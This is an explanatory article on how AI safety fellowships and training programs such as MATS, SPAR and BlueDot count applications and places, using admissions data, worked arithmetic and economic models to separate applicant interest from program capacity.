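# Application and intake numbers of AI safety fellowships and training programs

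## What are AI safety fellowships, and what do their intake figures count?

An AI safety fellowship is a temporary training program for people who want to help reduce the harm that artificial intelligence might do. Programs with this name range from twelve weeks of paid research under an established researcher to a weekly dinner discussion at a university. Most turn people away, and some publish how many applied and how many got in.

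AI safety is a young field, and its members disagree about what it covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) starts from the simplest definition, that AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. It argues that this definition fits poorly with how researchers and organizations in the field talk about their own work. The training programs' stated aims support that argument. One university course, the *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship*, concentrates on catastrophic risks from future systems, which its organizers consider neglected relative to their scale. MATS, a research fellowship with an unusually long record of applications, focuses on the risks from "unaligned" AI, meaning systems that do not behave as people intend. Applicants to these programs are therefore mostly people worried about a fairly specific set of risks, and their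 number is a poor measure of concern about other harms, such as biased hiring software.

The AI safety field set up its own training partly because it grew up largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts how researchers worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual ecosystem. They therefore could not count on existing degree programs to supply recruits. The programs also cite a shortage of people. MATS says it exists to solve a "talent bottleneck", and BlueDot, which runs online courses, tells prospective students that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. Both organizations recruit people into the field, so they have reason to stress the shortage.

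### Four kinds of program

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is one of the best-known **paid fellowships with a mentor**. Fellows normally work full time on a mentored research project in Berkeley or London for ten to twelve weeks. Many mentors come from AI companies and specialist research groups. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, a fellow in the winter 2027 cohort receives $1,600 a week, housing, travel, weekday meals and at least an hour a week with the mentor. For the following summer, MATS offers the same stipend and $24,000 of computing. The stipend and computing for a twelve-week place that summer come to $43,200, before rent, flights or the salaries of research managers. Each extra place also requires a mentor who is willing to supervise another person.

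The **unpaid project camp** runs on far less money. AI Safety Camp held its eleventh edition online from January to April 2026, and had no money for stipends when it invited proposals. People with some research experience apply first, as project leads, and the organizers help them improve their plans. The camp then publishes the projects, and others apply to join the teams. The leads choose their teams and must put in at least ten hours a week. In a fundraiser for that edition, AI Safety Camp asked donors for $70,000 to host 35 projects without stipends, or $300,000 to host 40 with them. Even without stipends, the camp needs enough capable people to volunteer as leads.

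An **online course with discussion groups** offers no research post or stipend. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* is free and takes about 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. Participants read and write on their own, then meet about eight peers on a video call with an expert facilitator. To run the course, BlueDot mainly needs facilitators. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?*, a facilitator on an earlier BlueDot course earned £1,180 for taking one group through the whole program and £940 for each further group, roughly what MATS pays one fellow for a week.

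The **university reading group** is the most modest of the four. At MIT, the student group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) runs an eight-week one. According to MAIA's *Get Involved*, sections of about ten people meet weekly with two facilitators, the group provides dinner, and nobody has to read anything between meetings or know the subject beforehand. Such a group needs a room, money for food and students who know enough to lead a discussion. Those students can be scarce. *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* calls experienced facilitators "a real bottleneck" on how many people the program can accept. Many universities have no group to apply to. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to start one, found groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities.

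MIT AI Alignment also calls its reading group a fellowship, so a count of "fellowship applications" may refer to people who want to leave a job for three months of research or to people who want to spend an hour or two a week on an introduction. Some programs fall between these types. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, gives participants a mentor and a research project, but it is online and unpaid. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorted several dozen programs by how ready an applicant should be, and put SPAR and AI Safety Camp at the same level as ERA, a paid in-person fellowship. One commenter called that "wild" and proposed separating the part-time unpaid programs from the full-time paid ones.

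### From interest form to enrolment

MATS has the most elaborate admissions process of these examples, and its steps show where a count can start and stop. Before applications open, MATS may offer an expression-of-interest form for people who want to hear about the launch. The form takes minutes to fill in and involves no commitment.

The application window is the period when a program accepts applications for a cohort. For winter 2027 it ran from August 18 to September 6, 2026. The general application asks for a person's background, some written answers and the names of two references. One successful applicant to the previous cohort wrote in *My MATS 11.0 application experience* that this part took about two hours. A week later the applicant was invited to the second stage, which began with a coding test and a test of research judgement that together took about four hours. The applicant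 then applied to "streams", the research agendas that one or more mentors lead. Applying to nine streams meant answering 14 questions in some 4,500 words, which took 20 to 25 hours.

Mentors then read the applications to their streams, interview or test the people who interest them, and rank those they would take. Eight of the nine streams rejected this applicant. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, held a 25-minute interview, for which the applicant had prepared for ten hours. MATS matches the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own and sends each successful applicant one offer. Enrolment is a separate step because people can decline. This applicant accepted, giving up a place on a master's program and cancelling the housing for it. In an earlier cohort, MATS invited another person from the rankings when someone declined, according to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*.

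An "applicant" could reasonably be anyone who submitted the interest form, finished the general application, or completed the tests. The last group has spent several hours applying, about six in the case above, whereas the first has only expressed interest. Programs define the term differently, and the definition greatly affects the apparent odds of admission. MATS made 126 offers for its summer 2026 cohort, and its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives enough detail to calculate the odds of an offer from several starting points.

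| Who counts as an applicant | People | Offers as a share of them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 2,203 | 5.7% |
| Those who passed the first screen | 1,991 | 6.3% |
| Those who reached review by mentors | 804 | 15.7% |
| Those whom at least one stream tested, interviewed or ranked | 519 | 24.3% |

All four percentages describe the same intake. The definitions therefore have to be strict:

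- An **application count** is the number of applications a program reports for one intake. Sources differ on whether they include unfinished ones.
- A **completed application** is one in which the person finished every part required at the stage being counted.
- A **cohort** is the group that a program admits to one round.
- **Places** are the number of people a program can admit to a cohort with the money, mentors and staff it has.
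- The **acceptance rate** is people admitted divided by applications, and it needs the definition of "application" beside it.

The numerator in that division can also change, depending on whether it counts offers or enrolments. In summer 2026, mentors ranked another 63 people, whom MATS put on a waiting list.

### One person, several counts

The number of applications can also exceed the number of people who applied, sometimes only slightly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, seven more than the table above, which matches the seven people who appeared twice in the records. The difference is much larger when applications are counted by research track. Applicants to that cohort could choose several tracks, and adding up the applicants to each track gives 3,465, over 50% more than the number of individuals.

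SPAR invites people to apply separately to as many projects as they like. In autumn 2025, according to SPAR, 13% of people who sent one or two project applications got into a project, compared with 33% of those who sent six to ten. These figures give applicants a reason to send more, although people who send more may simply be stronger candidates. Readers of a SPAR total therefore need to know whether it counts applicants or project applications.

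The overlap between programs is harder to see. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) recorded applying to seven: SPAR, MATS, Astra, ERA, LASR, MARS and an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. Three made offers, two rejected the application, one application was withdrawn and one was still pending. Adding up the seven programs' figures would count this one person as seven applicants and three successes. The first long application also made later ones less work. Astra accepted the coding score and references that MATS had already collected, and yeedrag found that most fellowships ask similar questions, so a polished answer for MATS could be reused elsewhere.

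The same people also reappear over time. About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants told MATS they had applied to an earlier cohort, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* examined rejection letters from more than 20 organizations and found that almost all of them told people to reapply and nearly half recommended BlueDot. BlueDot presents its technical course as preparation for MATS, Astra, SPAR and other programs. A person who moves from a reading group to a course to a fellowship may be counted at each step, and sometimes twice at the same step if they reapply.

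Nobody can yet subtract these repeats from the totals. Kairos, which runs SPAR and supports university groups, is piloting a shared database of participants and applicants, but only with a few organizations so far. Fellowships often review the same candidates independently, and *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes reducing this duplication with letters of recommendation from one program to another. Adding up applications across programs will therefore overstate the number of interested people by an unknown amount. Comparing one program's figures over time is more reliable, as long as its definition of an application doesn't change.

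### Why historians would want the figures

Accounts of how AI safety grew tend to credit ideas, money or progress in AI. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* is mainly a history of ideas. It shows how web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prizes spread effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), existential risk and AI safety itself. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) argue that as AI improved, companies put it to use everywhere, and the unforeseen effects brought safety to public attention. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) combines the two explanations, tracing the field's intellectual roots to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky but its formal beginnings to the mid-2010s, when organizations were starting to adopt AI.

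The programs' own history readily supports the case for money. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded most university AI safety groups before handing that job to Kairos. Kairos has now raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) mentions old fears of a technological singularity, the spread of machine learning into critical infrastructure and the interest of philanthropists within a few sentences, without ranking them.

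The usual evidence doesn't help much in ranking them either. Jobs, research groups and, to a large extent, published papers appear only after somebody has paid for them. If a funder doubles its grants, the number of researchers can rise even though no more people want to do the work. Rejected applications are among the few records of people who wanted to get in when nobody had hired or funded them. Money still affects application counts, because a program has to exist before anyone can apply and a stipend attracts people, so the counts need careful handling before they can be used to separate interest from capacity.

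### The capability milestones

To test whether AI progress drives interest, one needs dates. A **capability milestone** is a dated AI release or result that drew wide attention. These are the main ones against which to compare the application windows:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced much of the public to language models.
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly more capable model.
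- **12 September 2024:** OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering.
- **20 January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download.
- **7 August 2025:** OpenAI released GPT-5.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic announced Claude Mythos.

The last is linked to applications more directly than by its date. Kairos reports that many people say recent events, such as Claude Mythos or an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, triggered their interest in AI safety.

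## How can application figures separate interest from capacity?

A fellowship cohort cannot be larger than the number of suitable people who apply, the number its mentors can supervise, or the number its budget covers. Whichever is smallest sets the size of the cohort:

participants = min(qualified applicants, mentor capacity, funded places)

"Min" means the smallest of the numbers in the brackets. A qualified applicant meets **the bar**, the lowest standard at which a mentor or program would admit an applicant if a place were free. **Mentor capacity** is the number of participants that willing and suitable mentors say they can supervise. **Funded places** are the number of participants the budget covers, including the costs of staff to look after them.

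Suppose a program has 300 qualified applicants, mentors for 150 people and money for 100. It admits 100. If 600 qualified people apply to the second round, it still admits 100. If 600 apply again in the third round and a donor pays for 200 places, it admits 150, because it runs out of mentors. Interest doubled in the second round and was flat in the third, but someone who saw only the cohort sizes would conclude that it was flat and then rose by half.

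A low acceptance rate is not much more helpful. Imagine three programs that each receive 1,000 applications and admit 100. The first has mentors and money for 200 people but finds only 100 who meet its standard. The second has enough good applicants and money to admit more, but mentors for only 100. The third has enough good applicants and mentors, but money for only 100. All three report a 10% acceptance rate, but a bigger grant would enlarge only the third. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* observes that far more people apply to AI safety programs than the programs can accept. That would be true even of the first program, so it doesn't establish that there is **held-back interest**, meaning qualified people who wanted a place and would have got one if there had been more.

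### Looking for slack

What a program had left over helps show which limit applied. A program that turned away mentors it considered suitable was not limited by mentor capacity, and one with funded places that nobody filled was not limited by money. If qualified people were still on the waiting list at the end, the program had enough good applicants. Two of these observations together usually leave only one explanation.

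The MATS waiting list for summer 2026 is an example of limited capacity. It had 63 people on it, and mentors would have taken more people than received offers. The list alone doesn't show whether money or mentors' time had run out.

When mentors specialize, the formula works only if applied to each research area separately. Suppose a program has 100 mentor places, half in interpretability (the study of how AI models work inside) and half in policy. If 150 qualified people want interpretability and 30 want policy, the program fills 80 places, leaves 20 empty and turns away 100 qualified applicants.

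Programs can also lower their admissions bar to fill places. A program with ten empty places three weeks before its start date may decide that the next ten applicants are good enough after all. Outsiders see only a full cohort, so a full cohort is weaker evidence of plentiful applicants than a waiting list is.

### Splitting growth into two parts

Programs rarely publish their slack, but many publish applications and admissions. Multiplying applications by the acceptance rate gives the number of people admitted. If everyone admitted takes part, it follows that

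growth factor of participants = growth factor of applications × change factor of the acceptance rate

A growth factor is the new figure divided by the old one, so a factor of 2 is a doubling. (If some people decline their offers, the formula needs a third factor for the change in the share who accept.)

A hypothetical program starts with 1,000 applications and 100 places. The qualified share of its applicants stays at 30%, and it has plenty of mentors.

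| Case | Applications | Participants | Acceptance rate | Growth from the start | Qualified people turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | – | 200 |
| Interest doubles, places fixed | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 1 = 2 × 0.5 | 500 |
| Places double, interest fixed | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 2 = 1 × 2 | 100 |
| Both double | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 2 = 2 × 1 | 400 |

The cohort doubles in each of the last two cases, but interest grows in only one. The acceptance rate is 10% at the start and again after both applications and cohort size have doubled, so a steady rate can accompany rapid growth. Telling the cases apart requires both application and intake numbers.

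The last column matters most for held-back interest, and it depends heavily on the assumption that 30% of applicants are qualified. If publicity brought in 1,000 extra applicants of whom only 20 were qualified, the acceptance rate would still fall to 5%, but the program would turn away 220 qualified people instead of 500.

US medical schools offer a real example with far larger numbers. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *2021 Fall Applicant, Matriculant, and Enrollment Data Tables* (2021) record 53,030 applicants in 2020 and 62,443 in 2021, a growth factor of 1.178. The share accepted by at least one school fell from 43.6% to 38.0%, a factor of 0.872. The product of the two factors is 1.026, which matches the 2.6% rise in the number of people accepted, from 23,105 to 23,711. From 2002 to 2021, applicants grew by 86% and acceptances by 35%.

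The formula is arithmetic, so it holds whatever caused the change. When places are fixed, the acceptance rate falls as applications rise, so a falling rate need not mean that a program decided to be more selective.

Application figures also depend on whether they are counted per cohort or per year. MATS's first autumn cohort was in 2026, when the program was moving to three cohorts a year to expand. If a program goes from two cohorts with 2,000 applications each to three with 1,500 each, applications per cohort fall by a quarter, while applications per year rise from 4,000 to 4,500. If cohorts stay the same size, places per year rise by half.

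### Which figure moves first

Whether applications or places rise first gives some indication of the cause. Suppose a striking AI release doubles the number of people who want to join a fellowship. Applications rise, but the organizers have already agreed a budget and signed up mentors, so the next cohort is about the size they had planned and the acceptance rate falls. The cohort grows only later, if donors react to the news or to the number of rejected applicants, and if more mentors agree to help.

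When money drives a program's growth, the cohort should grow before applications do. If a donor funds twice as many places and the same number of people apply, the acceptance rate doubles. Applications may then rise, because a larger program has more former participants to recommend it and is easier to get into. But if the program announces its expansion before the application window opens, applications and places may rise in the same round.

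Medical school admissions in 2021 resemble the first of these patterns. The number of applicants rose by more than twice as much as in any of the previous 19 years, while the number who enrolled rose by 1.9%, about as usual. AAMC's *Medical school applicants and enrollments hit record highs* (2021) explains that a medical school cannot quickly enlarge a class because it needs space, equipment, teachers and places for clinical training.

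Admissions staff mostly thought the events of the year had nudged people who were already considering medicine, and doubted that the surge came from people who had watched doctors fight the pandemic and wanted to join them. The pandemic had cancelled the jobs and travel that many had planned to do first, remote interviews had removed travel costs, and more people qualified for help with fees. Early figures for the following year were closer to pre-pandemic levels. So even when applications clearly rise before capacity does, the cause may be cheaper applications or people applying a year early. And if a surge fades before funding arrives, the cohort may never grow to match it.

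The best-documented example of a case driven by money is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's biomedical research. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how researchers responded by submitting more proposals. The NIH increased its awards in proportion, so the success rate stayed at about 25%. This resembles the case in which applications and intake both double.

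The years that followed show how a simple test based on timing can mislead. From 2003 to 2006 the NIH cut new awards by 20%, but submissions kept growing. Berg's *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates* reports that applications grew especially fast just after the doubling ended, and that within a couple of years the success rate fell from above 30% on his measure to 20% or less. Anyone who began the series in 2003 would see rising applications, a falling success rate and no increase in awards, which is what a wave of new interest would produce. The actual cause was the earlier funding, which had drawn people into research careers, and they now needed grants to keep their laboratories open.

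Two checks help separate these explanations: how the number of places changed in the years before applications rose, and how many of the applicants are new. Of the 9,413 additional medical school applicants in 2021, 8,177 (87%) were applying for the first time. At the NIH, much of the pressure came from the same researchers reapplying, and by 2007 successful applicants were submitting roughly two proposals for each award. A fellowship's share of returning applicants can help distinguish new interest from repeat attempts in the same way.

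Neither check provides a reliable timetable. Berg tried to predict NIH applications from the previous two years' budgets. His model fitted reasonably well at first, but it diverged from the actual figures after about 2015 and predicted large increases from 2022 that did not happen. Fellowships have much shorter records, so it would be unwise to assume that applications follow money, or money follows applications, after a fixed delay.

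### Markets where price does not clear

Economists have studied a similar problem since at least the early 1970s. In a textbook market, the price moves until buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. The quantity sold is then equal to both demand and supply. If something holds the price in place, people on one side go without, and the quantity sold equals whichever of the two is smaller. Karapanagiotis (2024), in *The R Package markets*, writes this "short-side rule" as

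Q = min(D, S)

where Q is the quantity sold, D is demand and S is supply. The fellowship formula has the same form, with supply divided into mentors and money.

The difficulty is that sales records contain only Q. Jaffee and Fair (1972), in *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium*, developed four ways of recovering demand and supply from such records, and tried them on the US housing and mortgage market. Three of the four use changes in price. If the price is rising, buyers probably want more than sellers are offering, so the quantity sold in that period is a point on the supply side. If it is falling, the quantity is a point on the demand side. The most ambitious version treats the size of the price change as a measure of the shortage:

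change in price = (D − S) / γ

where γ is a number to estimate from the data. A small γ means that even a slight shortage moves the price a lot. The remaining method needs no assumption about how prices move. It estimates which periods belong to which side at the same time as it estimates demand and supply. Nelson and Maddala (1974), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Models of Markets in Disequilibrium*, worked out how to fit four models of this kind, again using housing data.

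Fellowships most closely resemble the price-controlled markets in Maddala's *Methods of Estimation for Models of Markets with Bounded Price Variation* (1979). His main example is natural gas under a legal price ceiling. When the price reaches the ceiling, the gas has to be rationed some other way. A fellowship sets its stipend in advance and rations places through tests and interviews. It doesn't cut the stipend because 2,000 people applied, so changes in the stipend can't be used to detect a shortage of places.

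A fellowship's admission standard might serve as a substitute for a price. *Student Portfolios and the College Admissions Problem* (Chade, Lewis and Smith, 2014) presents a model in which colleges' admission standards act like prices that clear the market. If demand for a fellowship outgrows its places, its standard should rise. Measuring the standard would require giving applicants the same test, marked in the same way, for years, but fellowships change their tests and research areas, and mentors differ in what they look for.

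Even with a good measure of the bar, the methods would need a variable that shifts only one side of the market. To estimate demand, Maddala requires at least one variable that has no direct effect on demand, such as a cost that matters only to suppliers. Such a variable is hard to think of for these programs. A new grant increases places, but it may also pay for advertising and a higher stipend, which attract applicants. A famous AI release attracts applicants, but it may also lead donors to give and researchers to become mentors.

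A fellowship with two or three cohorts a year also produces only 10 to 15 data points in five years, during which it may have changed its application form several times. Fitting a model of this kind to so few points would suggest more precision than the data can support.

Fellowship data are better than sales records in one respect, because a fellowship receives a form from nearly everyone it turns away, while a shop keeps no list of customers who left without buying. Maddala discusses a comparable case, in which a government props up a crop's price by buying the surplus. Demand and supply are then both on record, which makes estimation easier. An application count is a somewhat less accurate record of demand, since it includes people who were never qualified and leaves out those who wanted a place but didn't think it was worth applying.

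### How the odds change the count

That last group can be large, because applying takes time. yeedrag spent 22 hours on an application to MATS, including the tests, and had heard that the acceptance rate for that cohort was 8%. Roughly speaking, applying is worthwhile if

p × V > c

where p is the applicant's own estimate of the chance of getting in, V is what the place is worth to them beyond their next-best option, and c is the cost of applying. If an hour is worth $30, 22 hours cost $660. At odds of 8%, the place has to be worth at least $8,250 for the application to pay off. If the odds fall to 4%, it has to be worth $16,500, and some people who still want a place will stop applying. (People who are rejected early spend fewer hours, so the real thresholds are lower.)

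Queues work in much the same way. Course notes from Clemson University (2005) derive a curve on which fewer people join a waiting list as the expected wait gets longer, and compare it to a demand curve. *Dynamic Matching in Overloaded Waiting Lists* likewise treats waiting time as working partly like a price.

An application count therefore measures how many people want a place at the odds they expect. If two programs take the same effort to apply to and each receives 2,000 applications, the one that applicants expect to accept 5% probably has more interest behind it than the one they expect to accept 20%. Changes in the expected odds can also hide growth in interest or create the appearance of it. After a surge in applications, news of the low acceptance rate may discourage people from applying to the next cohort, even though interest hasn't fallen. After a program expands, better odds may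 attract people who had wanted a place all along, which is one reason to expect applications to rise when funding does.

The evidence on how strongly people react to the odds is mixed. *The More You Know* (Gee, 2016) analyzed an experiment on 2.3 million users of the job site LinkedIn, a quarter of whom could see how many people had already applied for each job. Seeing the number made them 3.5% more likely to finish an application, and larger numbers did not put them off. Because the effect seemed larger among women and less experienced people, Gee tentatively suggests that any information makes applying feel less uncertain. But the jobs had an average of only 17 or 18 applicants when the experiment began, so the result is weak evidence about how people react to a fellowship with 2,000.

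Poor odds can also lead the same person to apply more widely. *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2021) studied families in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut, who were warned that they might not get any of the schools on their list. About 22% of them added more schools. Adding a school takes much less work than applying to a fellowship, though applicants can reduce the difference by reusing answers from one fellowship application in the next. If a well-known fellowship becomes harder to enter, its applicants may start applying to three or four others as well, which would raise application numbers across the field even if no new people became interested.

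## How have applications and places at MATS changed since it began?

The first round of MATS had about five participants, and MATS planned for 120 in summer 2026. Recorded applications have grown faster than places since 2023, but it is hard to say how much faster, because MATS changed its admissions process in that period, which changed what counted as a "completed" application.

### From a Stanford pilot to an independent nonprofit

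MATS began in late 2021 under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which ran it jointly with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Ryan Kidd, who took part in the pilot and is now co-executive director of MATS, described the pilot in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. The pilot had no open applications, so it has no acceptance rate. The organizers took nominations from an introductory AI safety course, and about five people ended up doing research.

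Anyone could apply to MATS for summer 2022. SERI had each mentor write selection questions, and applicants had to answer a separate set for each mentor they wanted. Successful applicants would spend four weeks reading part time, two weeks on a trial project and eight weeks in Berkeley, with grants totaling $22,000. SERI told applicants that it would rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admit a weak one.

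Kidd joined the staff after the pilot, Zhang left to co-found the Center for AI Safety, and Warlop left soon afterwards. SERI was still announcing the program in autumn 2022, but by November 2023 MATS called itself "previously SERI MATS". According to MATS's *Paul "Lorxus" Rapoport*, a profile of a former fellow, it became an independent nonprofit around the summer 2024 cohort. Kidd says this was because it had become too big for its fiscal sponsor, the established charity that had been handling its money.

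### The record by cohort

Most of the participant and mentor counts come from MATS's short published descriptions of each cohort. MATS calls summer 2022, with 31 fellows, its first full-scale program. It lists 58 fellows for the following winter and 98 for summer 2025. In March 2025, MATS (2025) put each of its two latest cohorts at roughly 80 to 90. The summer 2026 figures are plans that MATS announced before the cohort started.

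The last column is participants divided by applications, except for summer 2022, where it is the acceptance rate MATS reported. Dashes mark missing data. From summer 2024, the table also includes the numbers MATS uses for its cohorts.

| Cohort | Application window | Applications | Participants | Mentors | Participants as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, from late 2021 | Nominations only | – | About 5 | – | – |
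| Summer 2022 | Until May 22, 2022 | – | 31 | 7 | 33% |
| Winter 2022–23 | Until October 24, 2022 | – | 58 | 17 | – |
| Summer 2023 | – | 461 | 60 | 15 | 13.0% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Until November 17, 2023 | 429 | 63 | 20 | 14.7% |
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | Until April 7, 2024 | 1,184 | About 90 | 40 | 7.6% |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | Until October 6, 2024 | 878 | 80–90 | – | 9–10% |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | Until April 18, 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 57 | 6.7% |
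| Winter 2025–26 (9.0) | – | 1,296 | – | – | – |
| Summer 2026 (10.0) | December 16, 2025 to January 18, 2026 | 2,210 | 120 (planned) | 100 (planned) | 5.4% |
| Autumn 2026 (11.0) | May 12 to June 7, 2026 | – | – | – | – |

MATS accepted 33% of applicants for summer 2022, and the cohort had 31 fellows. If those 31 were everyone it accepted, about 94 people applied. The number would be higher if some of those accepted dropped out before the research began.

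Kidd counted 446 past fellows in early 2026, and by May MATS was advertising 527 alumni, which suggests that the winter 2025–26 cohort added about 80. That would make its acceptance rate about 6%. The estimate is rough because the cohorts up to summer 2025 add up to about 490 participants, not 446. MATS may count repeat participants only once.

No comparable source gives the number of applications for winter 2022–23. This is the most frustrating gap because the cohort was nearly twice the size of the one before, so the count would help show whether interest or capacity grew first. If MATS accepted 33% of applicants, as it did the previous summer, the 58 places would imply about 176 applications, and most of the rise to 461 would have come after MATS expanded. If it accepted 13%, as it did the following summer, they would imply about 446, and applications would already have risen sharply.

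The count for autumn 2026, once available, will be hard to compare with earlier counts. MATS had never run an autumn cohort before, and it added tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organizations, which probably attracted people who would not have applied to earlier cohorts.

### Where the recent counts come from

All five application counts since summer 2024 come from a set of 31 analyses of how MATS selects its fellows. The analyses name no author, and MATS (2026) is the best available description of their publisher. The text refers to MATS as "we", recommends changes for the autumn 2026 round, and draws on applicants' records and mentors' evaluations of their fellows, which an outsider could hardly have obtained without MATS's help. The author was therefore almost certainly on MATS's staff or working with its staff. An AI assistant may have written part of the text, since one technical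 note ends with "Saved to project memory".

The counts deserve more trust than the commentary. MATS describes the summer 2026 pool as about twice the size of the winter 2024–25 pool, when its own figures make it 2.5 times as large. The commentary on education is further off. It describes a slow trend towards applicants with fewer formal credentials, in which the bachelor's share has grown and the doctoral share has shrunk modestly. The table beside it gives these shares:

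| Cohort | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
| Summer 2025 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| Summer 2026 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

From summer 2024 to winter 2025–26, the bachelor's share fell by nine percentage points and the doctoral share rose by eight, the reverse of what the commentary describes. The doctoral share in the summer 2026 row is much lower, but MATS left out the quarter of applicants whose education level was blank. The true share could be anywhere from 8%, if none of them were at doctoral level, to 33%, if all of them were, so it's unclear whether the share rose or fell.

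The table is the better guide, and it suggests that applicants were becoming more highly educated, at least until the start of 2026. Multiplying its percentages by the total number of applicants shows that those at doctoral level rose from about 240 to 360 between summer 2024 and winter 2025–26, while those at bachelor's level fell from about 520 to 450. A doctorate doesn't prove that someone can do AI safety research, but there is no sign in these figures that more beginners were applying.

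### Why summer 2025 has two acceptance rates

For summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who submitted its first-stage general application and about 7% of those who completed every stage, including the separate applications to particular mentors.

If the 98 fellows were 4.3% of first-stage applicants, about 2,280 people began an application. The fellows were also 6.7% of the 1,454 completed applications in the table, which fits the "about 7%". So roughly 800 people, more than a third of those who began, never finished. Kidd gave similar figures in the podcast, 4% to 5% of those who filled in the initial form and 6.5% to 7% of those who also applied to mentors. He suggested that prospective applicants focus on the higher rate, which is reasonable if they intend to finish.

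This distinction complicates the summer 2026 count, because that year MATS centralized the review of applications and screened people before they could apply to mentors. MATS's overview of the process says about 600 people reached the mentor stage, although its stage-by-stage count gives 804. Its 2,210 "completed" applications must therefore include well over a thousand people who never applied to a mentor. The summer 2025 figure of 1,454 apparently left such people out. The closest match for 2,210 is the estimated 2,280 first-stage applicants in summer 2025, and on that comparison applications didn't grow. Counting only the people who reached the mentor stage would understate the 2026 figure, since MATS screened out most of the others before they could apply to a mentor.

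Applicants in the earliest counts probably each did more work to apply. For winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda, who mentors interpretability research, asked applicants to spend around ten hours on a small open problem and show their findings. The general application for summer 2026 took one to two hours. Some people who completed it might have given up on the earlier task.

MATS reported an acceptance rate of about 15% for both summer 2023 and the following winter, but the two rates count people at different stages. The summer rate, given in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues, 2023), counts the 69 people admitted to an online training phase. Only 60 went on to the research phase, or 13.0% of applicants. The winter rate counts the 63 people who reached the research phase. It excludes 20 of the 30 people Nanda admitted to his own training phase, since he kept only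 ten. Including those 20 would raise the winter rate to about 19%. MATS therefore became slightly easier to enter that winter, whichever stage is used.

Acceptance rates also varied widely between mentors. In summer 2023, the program turned away more than 80% of applicants overall, while individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 0% to 31%. According to utilistrutil and colleagues, the mentor with the 0% rate received no applications that met their standards.

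### How fast have applications grown?

Winter cohorts attract fewer applications than summer ones. Applications fell by 7% from summer 2023 to the following winter, by 26% a year later and by 11% the year after that, and each time they rose again for the next summer. The measured growth rate therefore depends heavily on which seasons are compared. Applications grew 2.5-fold from winter 2024–25 to summer 2026, a period of about 15 months, but by only 9% from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26, a slightly longer period.

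There is little evidence that students are more available for MATS in summer than in winter. They made up about a third of the summer 2023 cohort and almost half of the next winter's. MATS reports that the share of students among applicants varied fairly little.

Comparing summers with summers and winters with winters gives these growth rates:

| Period | Applications | Total growth | Growth per year |
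|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 to summer 2026 | 461 to 2,210 | 4.79 times | 1.69 times |
| Summer 2023 to summer 2025 | 461 to 1,454 | 3.15 times | 1.78 times |
| Summer 2024 to summer 2026 | 1,184 to 2,210 | 1.87 times | 1.37 times |
| Winter 2023–24 to winter 2025–26 | 429 to 1,296 | 3.02 times | 1.74 times |
| Winter 2024–25 to winter 2025–26 | 878 to 1,296 | 1.48 times | 1.48 times |

In *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, Kidd (2025) wrote that September that applications had been increasing by 70% per year. The two summers to 2025 give 78%, so his figure was, if anything, slightly low. On the podcast a few months later, he said applications were growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year "depending upon how you slice it", and guessed that growth would continue at about 1.5. The published counts match that range almost exactly, with the highest growth in periods that start in 2023 and the lowest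 in periods that start in 2024.

A large part of the growth in MATS applications happened in a single year. Applications grew by a factor of 2.57 from summer 2023 to summer 2024, and by a factor of 2.05 between the winters following those summers. Since then, they have not grown by more than a factor of 1.52 in any year. The 2023 counts come from reports MATS wrote at the time and the later ones from the 2026 analysis, so a change in who counted as an applicant could have exaggerated the jump. In summer 2025, for example, 57% more applications were started than finished. Correcting for a difference of that size would still leave growth by a factor of about 1.6 from summer 2023 to summer 2024.

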